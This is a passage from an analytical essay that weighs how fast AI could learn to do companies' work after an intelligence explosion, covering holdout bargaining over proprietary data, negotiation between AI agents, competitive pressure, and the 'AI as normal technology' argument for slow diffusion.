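A company might also refuse because it expects to make more money by being the last to sell. Forethought gives the example of a sandwich industry with three companies, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp, which each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their knowledge to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the company that kept its knowledge takes $4 of that because nobody else can supply what it has.

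That leaves $1 for the AI company and the two sellers to share, but the sellers used to earn $2 between them. So no two companies will sell without the third. If all three are about to sell, each can hope to get $4 by backing out. To keep them all in, the AI company would have to pay each of them $4, or $12 in total, which is more than the $9 the industry would earn. The three companies may therefore end up selling nothing and earning $3 in total.

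The AI company could avoid this by offering each company $2 under a contract that takes effect only if all three sign. A company that refused would then earn the old $1 instead of $4, so all three would gain by signing, and the AI company would keep $3. But the contract gives each company a veto, and the last to sign may demand a large share of that $3. The offer works only if the companies believe that the AI company will not raise it.

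The example also assumes that nobody can replace what Cheese Corp knows, and Forethought is unsure how realistic that assumption is. If the AI company could rediscover the knowledge by experiment for $2 a year, it would not pay Cheese Corp more than $2. Paying all three companies that much would cost $6, well below $9. Holding out is therefore most profitable when outsiders can't reproduce the knowledge, which is also when refusal slows progress the most.

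Bargaining can also fail between just two parties. Forethought compares this failure to war, which countries sometimes fight even though both would be better off with peace. If a chipmaker thinks its data are worth $12 billion and the AI company thinks they are worth $8 billion, no price will satisfy both. The chipmaker also has a reason to exaggerate their value. Its chief executive may refuse even a generous offer because she wants to keep running the business.

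### Could AI agents do the bargaining?

AI agents might make this negotiation much cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?* argues that agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist partly to avoid such costs.

Soren Larson disputes this conclusion in *Against the Coasean Singularity* (2026), which Forethought cites as a strong case for pessimism. According to *The Death of the Middle*, which summarises the essay, Larson argues that companies give away valuable information when they negotiate. A company that invites bids for a project shows its competitors what it considers important. When everybody can use the same AI models, private information is one of the few advantages left, so companies have more reason to guard it. Larson also reports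 that agents in early experimental economies often chose to make everything themselves instead of trading.

Larson gives a good reason to expect refusals, but another part of the essay suggests that they might not matter much. It dismisses traditional data collections and specialist knowledge as "cope" because sufficiently capable AI would make them less valuable. Knowledge of a company's current situation, such as what its customers are about to order, would remain valuable for running the company, but an AI trying to invent a better way to make chips could often do without it.

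Agents can also fail to agree simply because their rules are too rigid. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two. They never reach a deal, even if both sides would accept the discounted price. More capable agents could notice the problem and change their approach, so this obstacle seems less lasting than an owner's fear of revealing too much.

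### Pressure from competitors

Forethought expects competition to overcome much of the resistance. Once one company in an industry uses AI to do most of its work, the others will struggle to hold out. Suppose two chipmakers sell a chip for $100 that costs them $90 to make. One lets AI learn its work, cuts its cost to $60 and lowers its price to $80. If the other matches that price, it loses $10 on every chip.

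The second company could try to persuade the rest of the industry to keep AI out. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. In its model, all companies would do better if they all automated less, because workers who lose their jobs buy fewer goods. But each company gains by automating, and none can see how much its rivals have automated, so they can't make an agreement that holds. The model doesn't cover the sale of data, but an agreement to keep data from AI would be similarly hard to police.

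It is less clear how quickly this pressure works. If the second chipmaker has saved $20 for each chip it sells in a year, it can match the lower price for two years. Its rival may also lack the factory space to supply the second chipmaker's customers. The pressure is even weaker on a hospital with no competitor nearby, and a government department faces almost none. Forethought's main estimate covers only competitive industries, where it guesses that AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

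### Two arguments that a year is too short

Some people who have installed data systems in large companies expect AI to spread only as fast as people can negotiate. They compare it to the computer, which executives had to decide to buy and staff in each company had to find uses for. A large business software system can still take more than a year to set up. If a company took six months to agree terms, four to record its staff and three to test the result, it would miss Forethought's deadline even if the AI learned instantly.

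But thousands of companies could go through those 13 months at the same time. The software the installers sold also needed many skilled people at each site, and capable AI could do much of their work. The installers' argument is therefore better evidence for a delay of a year or two at a typical company than for a delay of decades across the economy.

David Hugh-Jones's *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) argues that tacit skills may carry over poorly even between similar jobs. An AI that had learned to be a town planner in Leeds might still have much to learn in Bristol, and two hedge funds may trade quite differently. People take years to specialise, and Hugh-Jones sees no reason to assume that a very intelligent AI would avoid this. He distinguishes "cognitive AGI", which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job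 as well as a person. He expects AI to master fields slowly, one after another.

Forethought and Hugh-Jones agree that skills carry over poorly but disagree about how long AI would take to learn new ones. A planner who moves from Leeds to Bristol has to learn the second city after the first, whereas copies of an AI could learn both at once, along with every other city that gave them access. Poor transfer would greatly increase the number of recordings and agreements AI companies need, but it would add much less time if they could make those agreements at the same time. One reader of Forethought's newsletter agreed that learning methods carry over well, but expected longer delays from collecting data in each field and fitting AI into existing workplaces.

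### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but through many separate decisions about how to use them. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their prediction that large economic and social effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades".

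Their account separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online law journal, a developer invents a better language model, a software company uses it to build a legal research tool, and law firms then adopt the tool. An intelligence explosion would greatly speed up invention, but it would speed up diffusion less if law firms still had to test the tool, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

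*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) applies this to a profession in which AI is already very capable. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. AI shortens the executing, but they think better models alone won't overcome the obstacles to automating the other two. Deciding what to build often requires the kind of local knowledge that Hayek described. But their argument assumes that companies will keep leaving those decisions to people. A company that let AI choose its products and deal with its customers could move faster, and if it did well, its rivals would be under pressure to follow.

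Narayanan (2026) has since said, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that his and Kapoor's account holds unless there is a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but does not think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will study self-improving AI and the obstacles to its use. They call advanced AI transformative, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than AI's abilities do.

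The exception matters because Forethought's forecast starts from such a discontinuity. Both accounts are consistent with slow adoption if there is no explosion. They differ on what would happen after an explosion, when AI could do far more of the persuading, testing and reorganising that adoption requires.

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes AI adoption as so normal that it is boring. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but it doesn't test Forethought's estimate, because the AI people used in 2026 still learned much less efficiently than they did. A gain like the support tool's 15% gives a company far less reason to reorganise, or to give up its secrets, than an AI that could learn most of its work would.

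### The first year after an explosion

If Forethought is right, companies in competitive industries would start signing exclusive deals within months, and by the end of the year AI would have learned to do most of their work. Forethought's estimate covers only the learning, so AI might not yet be doing all of that work. For example, an AI that has learned a technician's job from video still needs a robot to do it. Hospitals, government departments and other organisations with few competitors could take longer.

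Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that much less would change that year. Businesses would buy better tools and run more trials, but most people would still have jobs, and managers would still be deciding which work to hand over to AI. On Hugh-Jones's view, AI might by then be expert in a few fields with plenty of training data but still a novice in many others. People who install data systems would expect many companies to have agreed to a trial but few to have finished one.

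AI could also change work faster than it changes research. If exclusive deals became common, AI might run most chip factories within a year, while each factory's AI had data only on that factory's machines and failures. Customers would get cheaper chips, but an inventor who needed to compare failures across the industry would still have to ask every company for permission.
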